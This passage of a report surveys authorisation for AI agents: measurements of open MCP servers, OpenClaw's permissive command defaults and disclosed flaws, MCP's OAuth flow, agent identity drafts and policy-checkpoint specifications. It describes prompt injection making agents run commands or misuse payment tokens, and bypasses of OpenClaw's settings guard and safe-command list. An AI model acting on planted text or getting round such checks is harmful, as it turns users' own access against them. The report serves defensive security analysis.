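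An open framework's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model, has the same weakness. A developer can write "Only refund verified customers" in the prompt, but unless ordinary code also checks that the customer is verified, the rule holds only if the model follows it.

### How many tool servers are open to anyone?

Tools can partly make up for a framework's missing checks by doing their own, but anyone can put an MCP server on the internet without such checks. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected devices and services. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each an opening MCP message, and confirmed 7,973 live servers.

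Of these servers, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication. Another 29% relied on a static key, which is a fixed password for software, and 30.45% used OAuth. A static key blocks anyone who doesn't have it, but it gives individual users no standard way to log in and consent to what an agent does with their accounts.

Zhou and colleagues sampled the open servers at random and found that most were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. One was a customer database that a company had meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

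*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much worse figure, with no OAuth on 380 of 414 internet-facing servers (91.8%). Part of the gap comes from definitions, because a server with a static key has authentication but no OAuth. In the larger study, 69.55% of servers had no OAuth, which is considerably closer to 91.8%.

Most of the rest probably comes from how Padilla chose the servers. Padilla tested servers by using their tools and, for ethical reasons, did not try to get past a login. This excluded servers that demanded credentials at first contact. Servers with OAuth often do this, so the sample was bound to contain few of them. Padilla later calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated servers", which the count doesn't support. In one of the study's own scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools to callers without credentials.

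| Study | Servers it counted | What it looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 that answered an MCP greeting | No authentication | 40.55% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same 7,973 | No OAuth | 69.55% |
| Padilla | 414 that allowed testing without a login | No OAuth | 91.8% |
| Padilla | 464 confirmed in one scan | Tools open without credentials | 23% |

Surveys of registries, which are public catalogues of servers, give different figures again. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the public MCP registry and flagged 9.57% as open to the network without authentication. Kraishan checked a sample of these flags by hand and found about 71% correct, which would put the true figure nearer 7%, plus any open servers the scan missed. But the total includes many servers that people install as packages on their own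 computers and that nobody can reach over the internet. By contrast, in a small sample of 179 registry entries, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports OAuth on 94.6% of the servers that ran on commercial hosting platforms.

Of these estimates, 40.55% is the best for the share of reachable servers that are open to anyone, because Zhou and colleagues did not exclude servers with logins. It doesn't measure how much harm is possible, because the count includes duplicates and gives a demonstration server that tells the time the same weight as one that can issue refunds. Of the servers in one of Padilla's scans, 41.6% were gone three days later. This turnover looks more like experimentation than business use, although the servers rated most dangerous disappeared less often than the others.

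Some of the open servers could do a lot of damage. Across 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to let a caller run commands on the machine without logging in. The count relied on the tools' names and descriptions because running commands on strangers' computers would have been unethical.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one security flaw in every one. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample leans towards weaker servers, because the researchers had to leave out 316 whose access restrictions were too tight for them to test. Even a flawless login would verify who is connecting without deciding what they are authorised to do.

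### Tools on the user's own computer

Many MCP servers run as programs on the user's computer, where the AI application starts them and exchanges messages with them directly. Because strangers can't connect to them over the internet, these servers have little need for a login. The studies of internet-facing servers leave them out, but Padilla suggests they may be the majority of MCP servers.

Local servers have a different problem. They usually hold too much authority because they run with the user's own credentials, network access and files. A tool for searching notes could also read the tax returns in the next folder, unless the user or the application confines it. If planted text misleads the agent, an unconfined tool becomes a confused deputy, able to use all of the user's access on an attacker's behalf.

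The tool can also change after the user has approved it. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the registry. About two in five had changed their description or destination but kept the same identifiers, and 370 had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Many of these changes were probably innocent, such as a new hosting provider or a clearer description. But the registry keeps no record of what each server's tools do, so a user who approved version one can't easily use it to see what changed in version two.

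### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. It can read email, manage files and run commands. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, wrote that it had millions of users around the time its creator joined OpenAI. Fort's company had just found and reported 15 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw.

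Unlike the frameworks, OpenClaw has access controls on by default. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a regular installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Most chat channels send unknown senders a pairing code and do not process their messages until the owner approves them, and group chats must be on an approved list.

These defaults control who may talk to the agent, but the defaults for what it may do are far looser. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that in the standard set-up for one trusted user, the agent runs commands on its host without asking for approval. The document calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority. An agent running outside a sandbox (a confined area for running code) can also read the conversations of every other agent on the same installation, including those with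 other users.

The project's reasoning is that each installation serves one person or a team whose members trust each other, and that people who don't should use separate installations, preferably on separate machines. This is coherent, and a person who wants an assistant to tidy files would soon tire of approving every command. But an attacker doesn't need to be a user, because the agent reads email and web pages that strangers wrote. With the default settings, a successful prompt injection could make the agent run any command available to it. OpenClaw itself advises users to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance, but its default for commands provides little such protection.

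This disagreement over what counts as a flaw makes OpenClaw's record hard to interpret. In a post about its security reports, OpenClaw counted 109 that the reporters had marked critical. It had published 14, which is still a lot for software with this much access, and closed the other 95 as invalid, many because they described the agent working as intended. The project judged these reports against its own trust model, which excludes attacks that rely on prompt injection alone. A company that expected approval before every command would judge some of them differently.

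Some of the confirmed flaws were in the very controls that users were relying on:

- A malicious web page could take over a user's installation, even one that accepted connections only from the same computer, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. OpenClaw fixed this in late January 2026, shortly before the details became public.
- A guard was meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that the developers kept a list of forbidden settings by hand, and the software gained new settings faster than they updated the list.
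- An optional list of safe commands could be bypassed, because OpenClaw checked a command in a different form from the one it then ran. The flaw appears in an advisory database kept by GitLab.

The settings guard shows why security engineers prefer to deny by default. If the developers had listed the settings the model was allowed to change, each new setting would have been blocked until someone added it to the list.

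The security company Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw as part of an OpenAI programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which summarises the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. OpenClaw has fixed all those it could act on. Recurring causes included permissions that did not carry over from one step of a request to the next, and long-running tasks that kept their access after someone revoked it. AgentCore has a similar problem with revocation, because its credentials can outlast a cancelled task.

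Outsiders can audit open code in this way, looking for flaws and confirming the repairs, which is an advantage. It is harder to know how many OpenClaw users have installed those repairs. Each user has to update their own copy, whereas a cloud provider can update its service for every customer.

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code but left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of a report in The Register. The release also lets several people share one agent in a cloud session, which is useful for teams but makes it more likely that people with different permissions at work will share a single agent's authority.

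## The case that shared standards will spread the controls

Developers who build on open frameworks have to write most of their own authorisation checks. With a shared standard, someone could write the code once and every framework could reuse it. Competing companies have already settled on OAuth for access to accounts and on MCP for connecting agents to tools. People who expect the controls to spread argue that the same companies can agree on how to state and check an agent's permissions, and that open frameworks could then add the controls with little work of their own.

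MCP's growth is the best evidence for this view. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of its July revision, puts downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads had grown fourfold during the year. AWS, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, which compete to host agents, all endorsed the revision. Download counts overstate the number of developers because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, and they don't show how many developers turned authorisation on.

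Most of the necessary standards may already exist. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an essay by a co-author of a draft on agent identity, calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. It argues that engineers have spent two decades building tools for login, delegation and monitoring that work at enormous scale, and that newcomers keep reinventing them for agents.

The controls may take more work to adopt than supporters of this argument assume. According to the MCP announcement, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. The software kits reduce that work, but each organisation still has to decide which permissions to grant.

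### How MCP authorisation works

Suppose the booking agent from the flight example reaches the payment service through an MCP server on the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in its 28 July revision, sets out what happens next.

The client (the application running the agent) first contacts the server without a token. The server rejects the request and replies with the address of a document that names its authorisation server, the service that issues tokens for it. The reply can also name the scope the agent needs, such as "bookings:read". The client then looks up how to use that authorisation server. This process, called discovery, saves developers from configuring each server by hand.

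The client also needs an identifier that the authorisation server will accept. In MCP's currently preferred method, this is a web address where the client publishes its details. The client and server can then work together without prior arrangement, which suits open frameworks because their users connect to servers that the frameworks' developers don't know about.

The client then requests a token by opening a browser page where the user logs in and approves the access. The request names the one MCP server that the token is for. The authorisation server sends back a temporary code, which the client exchanges for the token. The client must also present a secret that it created at the start of the login, so that a stolen code is useless without it.

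The July revision added a check on where an authorisation code came from. An attacker who runs one authorisation server might trick a client into handing over a code from an honest one. The client now has to compare the issuer named in the reply with the issuer it recorded earlier. However, the specification only recommends that authorisation servers include the issuer in the reply. If a server leaves it out and hasn't advertised that it will include it, the client proceeds without the check.

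The agent can now call the payment server, and the client attaches the token to every request. The server must check that the token is valid and was issued for that server. It must not forward the token to any service behind it, and needs a separate token to call one, such as a card processor. A malicious hotel-search server therefore can't use the token it receives from the agent to charge the user's card. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that this protection depends on the authorisation server supporting the binding of a token to one server. Clients must request the binding whether or not the authorisation server supports it.

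The agent's token covers only "bookings:read", so when the agent tries to pay the $847, the server refuses the call and names the missing scope, such as "payments:charge". The client requests a new token that covers both scopes, the user approves it, and the client retries the payment. MCP calls this step-up authorisation. The server may base the required scope on the call's inputs, so it could require a special scope for charges above $500. That comes close to AgentCore's refund rule, but each server's developer would have to write the check.

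Starting with a narrow token and widening it is much safer than granting every permission at the start, but the step-up flow only adds scopes. The client combines the new scope with the old ones so the agent keeps permissions it may need again, and no step removes "payments:charge" after the user has paid for the flight. If the agent reads a malicious web page ten minutes later, it may still hold a token that can charge the card.

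The revision also makes the calls easier for other software to check. Each request over the internet now carries the tool's name in a header, a labelled field outside the main message. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists support for copying selected inputs into headers. A company's gateway could then read the tool name and the amount without unpacking the main message.

### Optional for remote servers, absent for local ones

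The MCP specification marks authorisation "OPTIONAL", though some accounts describe it as mandatory. Those accounts may be confused by the many rules that bind a server once it supports authorisation, such as the rule against accepting another server's token. A server that offers its tools to anyone on the internet still complies with MCP, so the 40.55% of live servers that Zhou and colleagues found without authentication were not breaking the protocol. The protocol's spread did not by itself bring authorisation to them.

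The MCP specification advises servers that run on the user's own computer not to follow the authorisation flow and to take credentials from their environment instead, which usually means a key the user has saved in a settings file. If Padilla is right that local servers are the majority, the flow doesn't apply to most MCP servers.

OAuth was also never meant to control what a program does on the computer it runs on. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a desktop agent to clean up her downloads folder. The agent should be able to delete files in that folder, but only while it does this job. No standard connects her request to the operating system's permissions, so developers often install the agent with all the user's rights.

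A framework's tools may not use MCP. In LangChain, for instance, a tool can be an ordinary function in the developer's program. If the payment tool is such a function, no MCP server receives the call, so nothing in the MCP flow can block it.

### Letting the employer decide

In the Model Context Protocol's standard flow, each user approves each server separately. An employee with twenty work tools sees twenty consent pages, and the company can't easily control what its staff agree to. The protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that moves the decision to the company's login service, such as Okta.

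The employee logs in to the agent application once, through the company's login service. When the agent needs an MCP server, the application asks the login service for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement that the employee may use that server. The login service checks the company's rules before issuing it. The application then presents the ID-JAG to the MCP server's authorisation server and receives an ordinary access token.

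*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (ID-JAG; Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) builds on the token-exchange standard. It adds a way for a company's login service to confirm an employee's identity to an outside service that already relies on it for logins.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project declared the extension stable in June (Carleton, 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). The announcement listed Okta as the first login service to support it, Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients, and seven server suppliers, including Atlassian, Figma and Supabase. Competing companies have therefore adopted the same authorisation scheme, which is better evidence for the optimists than MCP's download figures.

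The extension is off by default. According to the Model Context Protocol group that coordinates adoption, it has no value unless the login service, the client and the server's authorisation server all support it. An open framework could add client support, but a small team without a company login service would gain nothing from the extension.

The extension also replaces the employee's consent with an administrator's rule. This should reduce permission requests, but the agent can still misuse a permitted tool.

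The project describes access as immediately revocable because an administrator can change the rule in one place. This is true of new requests, but an access token already issued would presumably keep working until it expired, as AgentCore's credentials do, unless the MCP server's authorisation server also received the change.

### Identities for agents outside the big platforms

AgentCore automatically gives each hosted agent a workload identity. An organisation can do the same for programs it runs itself by using SPIFFE, an established set of specifications. A service on the organisation's machines checks what program is running and where, then issues it a short-lived credential and a cryptographic key. The program's name is an address such as "spiffe://company.example/booking-agent".

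The WIMSE working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is extending the same approach to requests that cross several systems. Under its designs, a program signs each request with its key, so the receiving service can verify the sender even if the request has passed through a gateway. A thief who copies the credential from a log file can't use it without the key, whereas an ordinary OAuth token usually works for anyone who has it.

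Shared standards could close much of the gap between managed and self-run agents, but someone still has to operate the service that issues the credentials. Minutes of a June WIMSE meeting, published by the IETF (2026), describe issuing credentials as very dependent on the infrastructure. LangGraph could be written to use a SPIFFE credential wherever one exists, but it could not issue one on a server that lacks such a service.

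*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to put these parts together. Its six authors work at companies that include AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Their design, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), adds no new protocol. Each agent has one identifier and short-lived credentials, and uses OAuth to obtain authority from a user. The organisation keeps records that reveal tampering.

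Some of its rules are stricter than common practice in open frameworks. The language model must never have access to credentials, so that planted text can't make it reveal them. Clicking "approve" in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorisation until the agent has turned that click into a decision by the authorisation server, which can ask the user directly, for example through a phone notification. The approval hooks that Khan tested run inside the framework, so they would not meet this rule on their own. Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for such notifications is poorly suited to approvals halfway through a task.

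AIMS also recommends transaction tokens, which could protect the $847 payment once it reaches the payment company. The company would exchange the incoming token for a new one tied to this payment and its amount, and pass only the new token between its internal systems. An attacker who found the new token in a log could not use it for a larger charge. However, transaction tokens currently work only within one organisation's systems, so they don't carry the user's $1,500 limit from the agent to the payment company.

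The August version of *AAuth-Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a different foundation, in which every agent has its own signing key and publishes the information needed to verify it at a known web address. The agent signs its request, and the service decides what to allow based on the agent's identity. The agent doesn't need to register beforehand or share a secret with the service. This would help a developer whose agent runs outside any company platform and connects to services it hasn't used before.

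Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, now thinks OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. At a June meeting, he reported three deployments of AAuth, with four on the way, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). OAuth is far more widely used, but his view shows that the people who write these standards disagree about whether to extend OAuth or start again. A framework's developers may prefer to wait until that is settled.

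### Standards for the check itself

A company can know which agent is calling and still lack a shared way to block a particular tool call. Two projects, both with the initials ACS, launched within a week of each other to provide a shared method.

The Agent Control Standard launched on 27 May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance*. Its contributors include people from the security company Zenity. The standard defines checkpoints at which an agent platform must pause and consult a separate policy program. According to TechIntelPro, these occur when the agent receives input, calls a tool, moves from planning to action, stores a memory, runs code or calls another agent.

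At each checkpoint, the policy program checks the proposed action and returns one of three results: allow, deny or modify. In the merchant example, it could deny a change to the payout account unless the new account was on the merchant's list. It could also modify an outgoing email by removing a customer's phone number. The standard also has parts for recording what agents do and for keeping an inventory of them.

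Microsoft released its Agent Control Specification in early June. Hwang, reporting for Digital Today, lists four checkpoints: before the agent receives input, before it calls a tool, after the tool returns a result, and before the final answer reaches the user. A developer writes the rules in a policy file, separate from the agent's code. According to Microsoft, the possible verdicts are allow, warn, deny and escalate, and a policy can also remove sensitive text. The specification is meant to block the action if the policy program fails.

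Both projects aim to provide the check that Mellafe Zuvic found missing from LangChain and LlamaIndex. A merchant could then write one rule about payout accounts and keep it when switching frameworks. At present, the merchant would have to rewrite the rule as custom code for each framework.

Microsoft has published versions of its specification for four programming environments, so a developer can already add it to an existing agent. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, the developer wraps an email tool so that the program checks each call against a policy before and after the tool runs. The policy can allow, alter or block the email. Microsoft estimates that the tutorial takes about 20 minutes, but a real set of rules would take much longer to write and test.

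It is less clear whether any open framework has since built in either specification. CrewAI endorsed Microsoft's specification, and Microsoft quotes it as saying that agents need an open standard for such controls, but the endorsement doesn't change what the framework does when a developer installs it. Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the Agent Control Standard, says it is adopting that standard across its platform, but it sells security software and does not make an agent framework.

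### Which standards are finished?

The table gives the status of each specification. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless renewed. A working-group draft has more standing because a group of engineers has agreed to develop it.

| Specification | What it adds | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Trades one token for another | Published standard |
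| OAuth resource indicators | Bind a token to one server | Published standard |
| OAuth protected resource metadata | Lets a client find a server's authorisation server | Published standard |
| SPIFFE | Identities for running programs | Published outside the IETF and widely deployed |
| MCP authorisation | A login and token flow for tool servers | Published in July 2026, optional |
| MCP enterprise-managed authorisation | Control by a company's login service | Stable since June 2026, opt-in |
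| OAuth 2.1 | The updated base that MCP authorisation uses | Draft |
| ID-JAG | A login service's statement that a user may use a server | Working-group draft |
| WIMSE credentials | Common formats for a program's identity | Working-group draft, in final review in July 2026 |
| AIMS | Guidance on combining the parts | Working-group draft since September 2026 |
| AAuth | Agent identities without registration | Individual draft, revised in September 2026 |
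| Agent Control Standard | Checkpoints inside an agent platform | Early version, launched in May 2026 |
| Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | Checkpoints and portable policy files | Public preview |

Companies sometimes adopt controls before the standards behind them are final. Okta and Anthropic adopted enterprise-managed authorisation while ID-JAG, the specification it depends on, was still a draft. Early adoption lets useful controls spread sooner, but later changes to the draft could force adopters to rewrite their software.

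The standards are most mature in establishing identity and issuing tokens, and least mature in checking the details of an action, which is also where the audits found open frameworks weakest. Support for the identity work is broad but not unanimous. At the WIMSE group's July meeting, according to IETF minutes, one participant objected that AIMS confused basic definitions, and another doubted that every agent fits the group's idea of a workload. The group later adopted the draft, according to the status page for Kasselman and colleagues.

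### What the standards leave out

An orchestrator often creates smaller agents for parts of a job and lets them use its credentials. A speaker at the July meeting pointed out that every request then appears to come from the orchestrator. In the flight example, the payment service could not distinguish the booking agent's requests from those of an agent that should only compare fares. The speaker proposed a record of each handover. Others replied that existing methods could stop agents from sharing credentials, and that giving each agent its own key would solve the problem of identity.

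Separate identities would still not ensure that each agent has less authority than the one before. Token exchange allows the new token to be narrower but doesn't require it. Comparing two agents' permissions is also harder when the agents belong to different organisations, because "payments:charge" may mean one thing to a travel company and another to a bank. None of the finished standards in the table ensures that authority narrows at every handover.

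The purpose of the task is also missing. Chen and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. On Tuesday, it asks for permission to book a park and write to her calendar. The consent page lists the two scopes but doesn't mention the picnic, the park or the price. Alice can grant the request without knowing what she is paying for, or deny it and stop the task.

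If Alice changes her mind on Wednesday, OAuth offers no standard command to cancel everything connected with the picnic. It can revoke a token, but someone would have to track which tokens belong to which task. There is also no general way to prove that she approved this park at this price, rather than park bookings in general.

Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and place the translation of a mission into permissions outside the scope of AIMS. They also exclude the format of an organisation's policies, on the grounds that rules vary too much between deployments. These limits are sensible for an identity standard, but even a complete AIMS deployment would need someone to turn "the cheapest flight" into a maximum price.

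Standards for particular kinds of action may do better. AP2's signed mandates already express much of a shopping task, because purchases have common features such as a merchant and a price. It is harder to see an equivalent for "tidy up our customer database", where the acceptable changes depend on the company. Surapani and colleagues also say that one of the two main unsolved problems is limiting what an agent can piece together from separate permitted reads. Neither a better token nor a clearer scope provides such a limit.

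The standards' other unsolved problem is enforcement while the agent runs, which depends entirely on whoever adopts them. Under Microsoft's specification, the program that runs the agent has to request a verdict and then enforce it. If a developer adds the check to the email tool but forgets the payment tool, payments go ahead unchecked. An "escalate" verdict could also run into the flaw Khan found, because the framework controls whether other actions wait while a person considers the request.

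A framework's maintainers could remove much of this risk by sending every tool call through a checkpoint and refusing to run any call without a verdict. That would break many existing agents until their developers wrote policies for them, so maintainers have a reason to make the feature optional. Sceptics add that volunteer maintainers, unlike cloud providers, mostly don't earn money from enforcement. MCP spread because connecting to more tools made an agent more useful straight away. A mandatory checkpoint makes an agent safer, but developers would probably first notice it when a tool call stopped working. A project on agent identity at NIST, the US standards agency, could add outside pressure on maintainers.

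## The case that controls will stay with the platforms

Sceptics expect authorisation controls to stay with the managed platforms, where they are easy to add. Amazon, for example, can add a check to its gateway without persuading any framework's maintainers to adopt it. Sceptics can point to five possible causes of the platforms' lead: a provider controls the path its customers' calls take, can issue identities to their agents, sets the defaults, profits when customers depend on its controls, and may host easier tasks. An open framework would struggle to match some of these advantages, but its maintainers could change a default in the next release.

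### Who controls the path and the identity

On an Android phone, an app has to ask the operating system for access to anything sensitive, and the system applies the same permission rules however carelessly the developer wrote the app. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with MCP, where each server's developer has to write the authorisation logic. Some of the servers it describes check nothing. Many authorise access once and save the result without tying it to a particular agent, so a second agent can use access the user meant for the first. A smaller number ask for authorisation again when a different agent calls.

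A managed runtime can do much of what Android does. The provider runs the network around the agent, so it can block the routes to a tool that bypass its gateway. An open framework can't do this because it doesn't control the network. This is probably the platforms' most durable advantage, despite gaps such as the direct calls to Salesforce on AgentCore. But anyone else who runs the infrastructure has it too, so a company with its own servers could put a gateway and a firewall around a LangGraph agent.

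A cloud provider can also easily vouch for a program's identity, because it started the program. Google Cloud lists a built-in identity as a feature of its managed agent runtime, but also of Cloud Run, a general hosting service that accepts code in any language. An agent can therefore get an identity without a specialised agent platform. A large bank might run its own identity service, but a team of three with one agent probably wouldn't.

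### Different defaults for the same software

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, offers a platform called LangSmith that customers can use as a hosted service or run themselves. According to LangChain, the hosted service requires a valid key by default, while the self-hosted version has "No default authentication". LangChain makes both, so a difference in skill can't explain the gap. A reasonable explanation is that a hosting company has to tell its customers apart, whereas a self-hosted copy may run on a private network with its own login. These settings control who may use the agent and its saved conversations, not which tool calls the agent may make.

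Operators of open software often have to secure it themselves. Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents. Its documentation page, *API keys and authentication*, warns operators never to expose the server directly to the internet without proper protection. It tells them to turn off automatic login, replace the default secret key and put the server behind a separate login. Each step is simple, but the operator has to read the page and carry out all three.

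Defaults can also spread mistakes. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 114 let anyone register an application with any return address. An attacker could register their own address, trick a user into approving the login, and receive the code that gives access to the user's session. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers often chose this kind of registration because ready-made OAuth software included it by default.

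### Smithery's servers and everyone else's

Muhammad Abdullah Sohail of the University of Calgary compared hosted and independent tool servers in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, published in September 2026. Sohail sampled 150 servers from Smithery, a commercial platform for MCP servers, taking the 50 most used, 50 from the middle of the rankings and 50 from much further down. The comparison group was the 29 remote servers Sohail found in the official MCP registry. Sohail tried to connect to each server and list its tools without credentials.

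| | On Smithery | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Servers tried | 150 | 29 |
| Reachable | 56 | 20 |
| Required authentication | 53 | 10 |
| Open to anyone | 0 | 7 |
| Failed during the test | 3 | 3 |

All 56 reachable Smithery servers used the platform's own web domain, where a shared gateway requires a token before an MCP session can begin, so their developers didn't have to build that login. The operators of the other 20 reachable servers made their own arrangements, and seven of those servers were open. This is what one would expect if defaults matter. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the seven open servers had been scattered at random among all 76, they would all have fallen outside Smithery only about once in 28,000 tries.

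The sample is too small to support a general rule. With only 20 independent servers, the true share of open ones could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 59%. The 56 Smithery servers sit behind one gateway, so they mostly reflect one company's decision rather than 56 separate ones, and another host might leave the login to its customers.

Developers also chose where to host their servers. Sohail acknowledges that those who picked Smithery may have been more likely to set up a login anyway. A better test would compare the same servers before and after they moved to a platform.

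Sohail's measurement date is also a problem. The paper gives it as June 2025, but the official registry only opened on 8 September 2025, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The stated date therefore can't be right for the independent group. If Sohail measured the two groups months apart, part of the difference could come from changes in MCP over that time. The count of 29 remote servers is also odd, given that Kraishan scanned thousands of servers in the public registry in 2026. Even allowing for servers that run only on users' own computers, a count of 29 would suggest either a very new registry or an incomplete list.

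Some of the refusals are also ambiguous. Sohail counted a server as requiring authentication if it returned either of two standard error codes. Smithery warns in its documentation that filters against automated traffic can return one of them, so a few servers may have blocked Sohail's program even though they require no login. The documentation also describes a gateway that passes requests to servers hosted elsewhere. The gateway could require a token while the server behind it answered anyone who found its direct address.

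The larger study by Zhou and colleagues found 40.55% of live servers open, which gives some support to Sohail's figure of 35% for independent servers. The search engines it relied on may miss servers behind content delivery networks, which relay traffic for other companies' sites. At least 45 of the 56 Smithery servers were behind one such network, Cloudflare, so the study probably counted few servers like them. Sohail's comparison makes it more likely that a platform's default changes what developers end up with, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

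### Do the platforms profit, and do they get the easy work?

There is some evidence that companies reserve controls for paying customers. In mid-2025, LangChain offered custom authentication, which connects an agent to a company's own login system, on all its managed plans and its enterprise self-hosted plans, but not on its "Lite" self-hosted plans. LangChain has since extended the feature to every LangSmith plan, which weakens the case that it was limiting it to protect revenue. But LangChain still says the feature doesn't apply to developers who run only the open-source LangGraph library on their own servers.

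Microsoft has gone further in giving controls away. Its *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced open-source software for controlling agents while they run, and the toolkit now includes Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. Microsoft also sells cloud services and tools for overseeing agents, so it may lose little by giving away the code that checks a call. A company could offer the check for free and still profit from customers' dependence on its identities and logs.

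Google's advice supports the "easier tasks" explanation. Google Cloud recommends its managed agent runtime for agents written in Python whose owners want little operational work. For customers who need other languages, heavy customisation or strict control over private software components, it recommends Cloud Run or GKE, its service for running containers. It also says workloads with strict security and data-residency rules need a model that the customer hosts. Some of the most demanding work therefore goes to set-ups where the customer has more to configure.

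But the easiest work is also outside the managed platforms, including the test and demonstration servers that Zhou and colleagues found open. A developer who puts a toy weather tool online has little reason to protect it, and thousands of such tools would make independent developers look careless as a group. A fair comparison would match hosted and independent servers by what their tools can do, such as issue refunds, but neither server study did this.

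### Futurum's prediction

In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, Montenegro (2026) predicts that the profit motive will lead vendors to share communication formats but keep governance for themselves, and that no single control layer will become universal. Montenegro leads cybersecurity research at Futurum, an analyst firm that advises technology vendors. He argues that every vendor benefits from sharing MCP and A2A, a protocol that agents use to contact one another, because its agents can then reach more tools and more agents, and no vendor loses customers by sharing the message format. Vendors have a reason to keep control of agent catalogues, audit logs and rules for managing agents over their lifetime, because these make it harder for a customer to leave.

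Montenegro advises companies to treat uncontrolled agents as shops treat theft, by steadily reducing losses without expecting to eliminate them. The report also recommends that vendors build products to oversee agents across several platforms, since no cloud provider has a good reason to do that neutrally. Futurum's clients would benefit if customers believed this, so the forecast needs supporting evidence from outside the firm.

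The report's best evidence for this case is that two rival specifications, both called ACS, have checkpoints that don't fully match. The Agent Control Standard has separate checkpoints for storing a memory and calling another agent, while Microsoft's eight include neither. A company with a rule about stored memories would have to apply it elsewhere in Microsoft's version.

Later events give the forecast less support. Montenegro described the Agent Control Standard as centred on one security vendor, Zenity, but it is now part of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used security guidance. Microsoft's specification can also evaluate rules written in Cedar, AgentCore's policy language. A customer would still have to adapt the rules, because the two systems describe tools and requests differently,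 but a shared rule language is already closer to shared governance than Montenegro's argument implies.

Montenegro accepts that a legal mandate could override the vendors' incentives, and thinks financial regulators are the most likely to act first. The effect would depend on what the law required. Requiring platforms to accept each other's controls would weaken the forecast, but requiring banks to check every payment an agent makes could strengthen it, because many banks would comply by buying the check from a cloud provider. Montenegro also credits compliance requirements for the spread of OAuth but offers no evidence for this, and OAuth had an obvious commercial use because it let applications access an account without the user's password.

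The other possible exception is that a control hook, the point where an agent pauses for a decision, may be no more than a message format. The hook sends a request, such as one to approve an $847 payment, and receives a decision based on a rule the customer still sets. Pillar Security compares the Agent Control Standard to OpenTelemetry, a shared format in which programs report what they are doing. Monitoring vendors accept it and compete on what they do with the reports. If control hooks are similar, Montenegro's own account of why MCP succeeded implies that vendors will adopt them.

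Montenegro replies that a hook determines what an agent may do, which brings legal liability and questions about who owns the decision, so a platform gives up something valuable by sharing it. This argument applies to the decision itself, but much less to the format used to communicate it. With MCP's enterprise-managed authorisation, Anthropic already lets Okta, as the customer's login service, decide whether an employee may use a particular server through Claude, but Okta doesn't compete with Anthropic to build agents. A harder test would be whether AWS lets software from Microsoft, a competitor, decide what agents on AgentCore may do.

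Montenegro proposes watching whether major frameworks build in support for the Agent Control Standard within 12 months, by about June 2027. At the time of the report, LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK had not. AutoGen is a poor test because Microsoft now only maintains it. A more serious problem is that the argument concerns cloud companies protecting their catalogues and logs, while the test concerns frameworks. LangGraph's maintainers might leave the hooks out for reasons unrelated to AWS's profits, such as to avoid breaking existing agents.

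The forecast that no single control layer will become universal is probably right, but it supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because controls could still spread to most open frameworks through two or three competing specifications. Agent catalogues and logs are more likely to stay with the platforms, because providers have little to gain from making them easy to move.

### Running open frameworks on managed platforms

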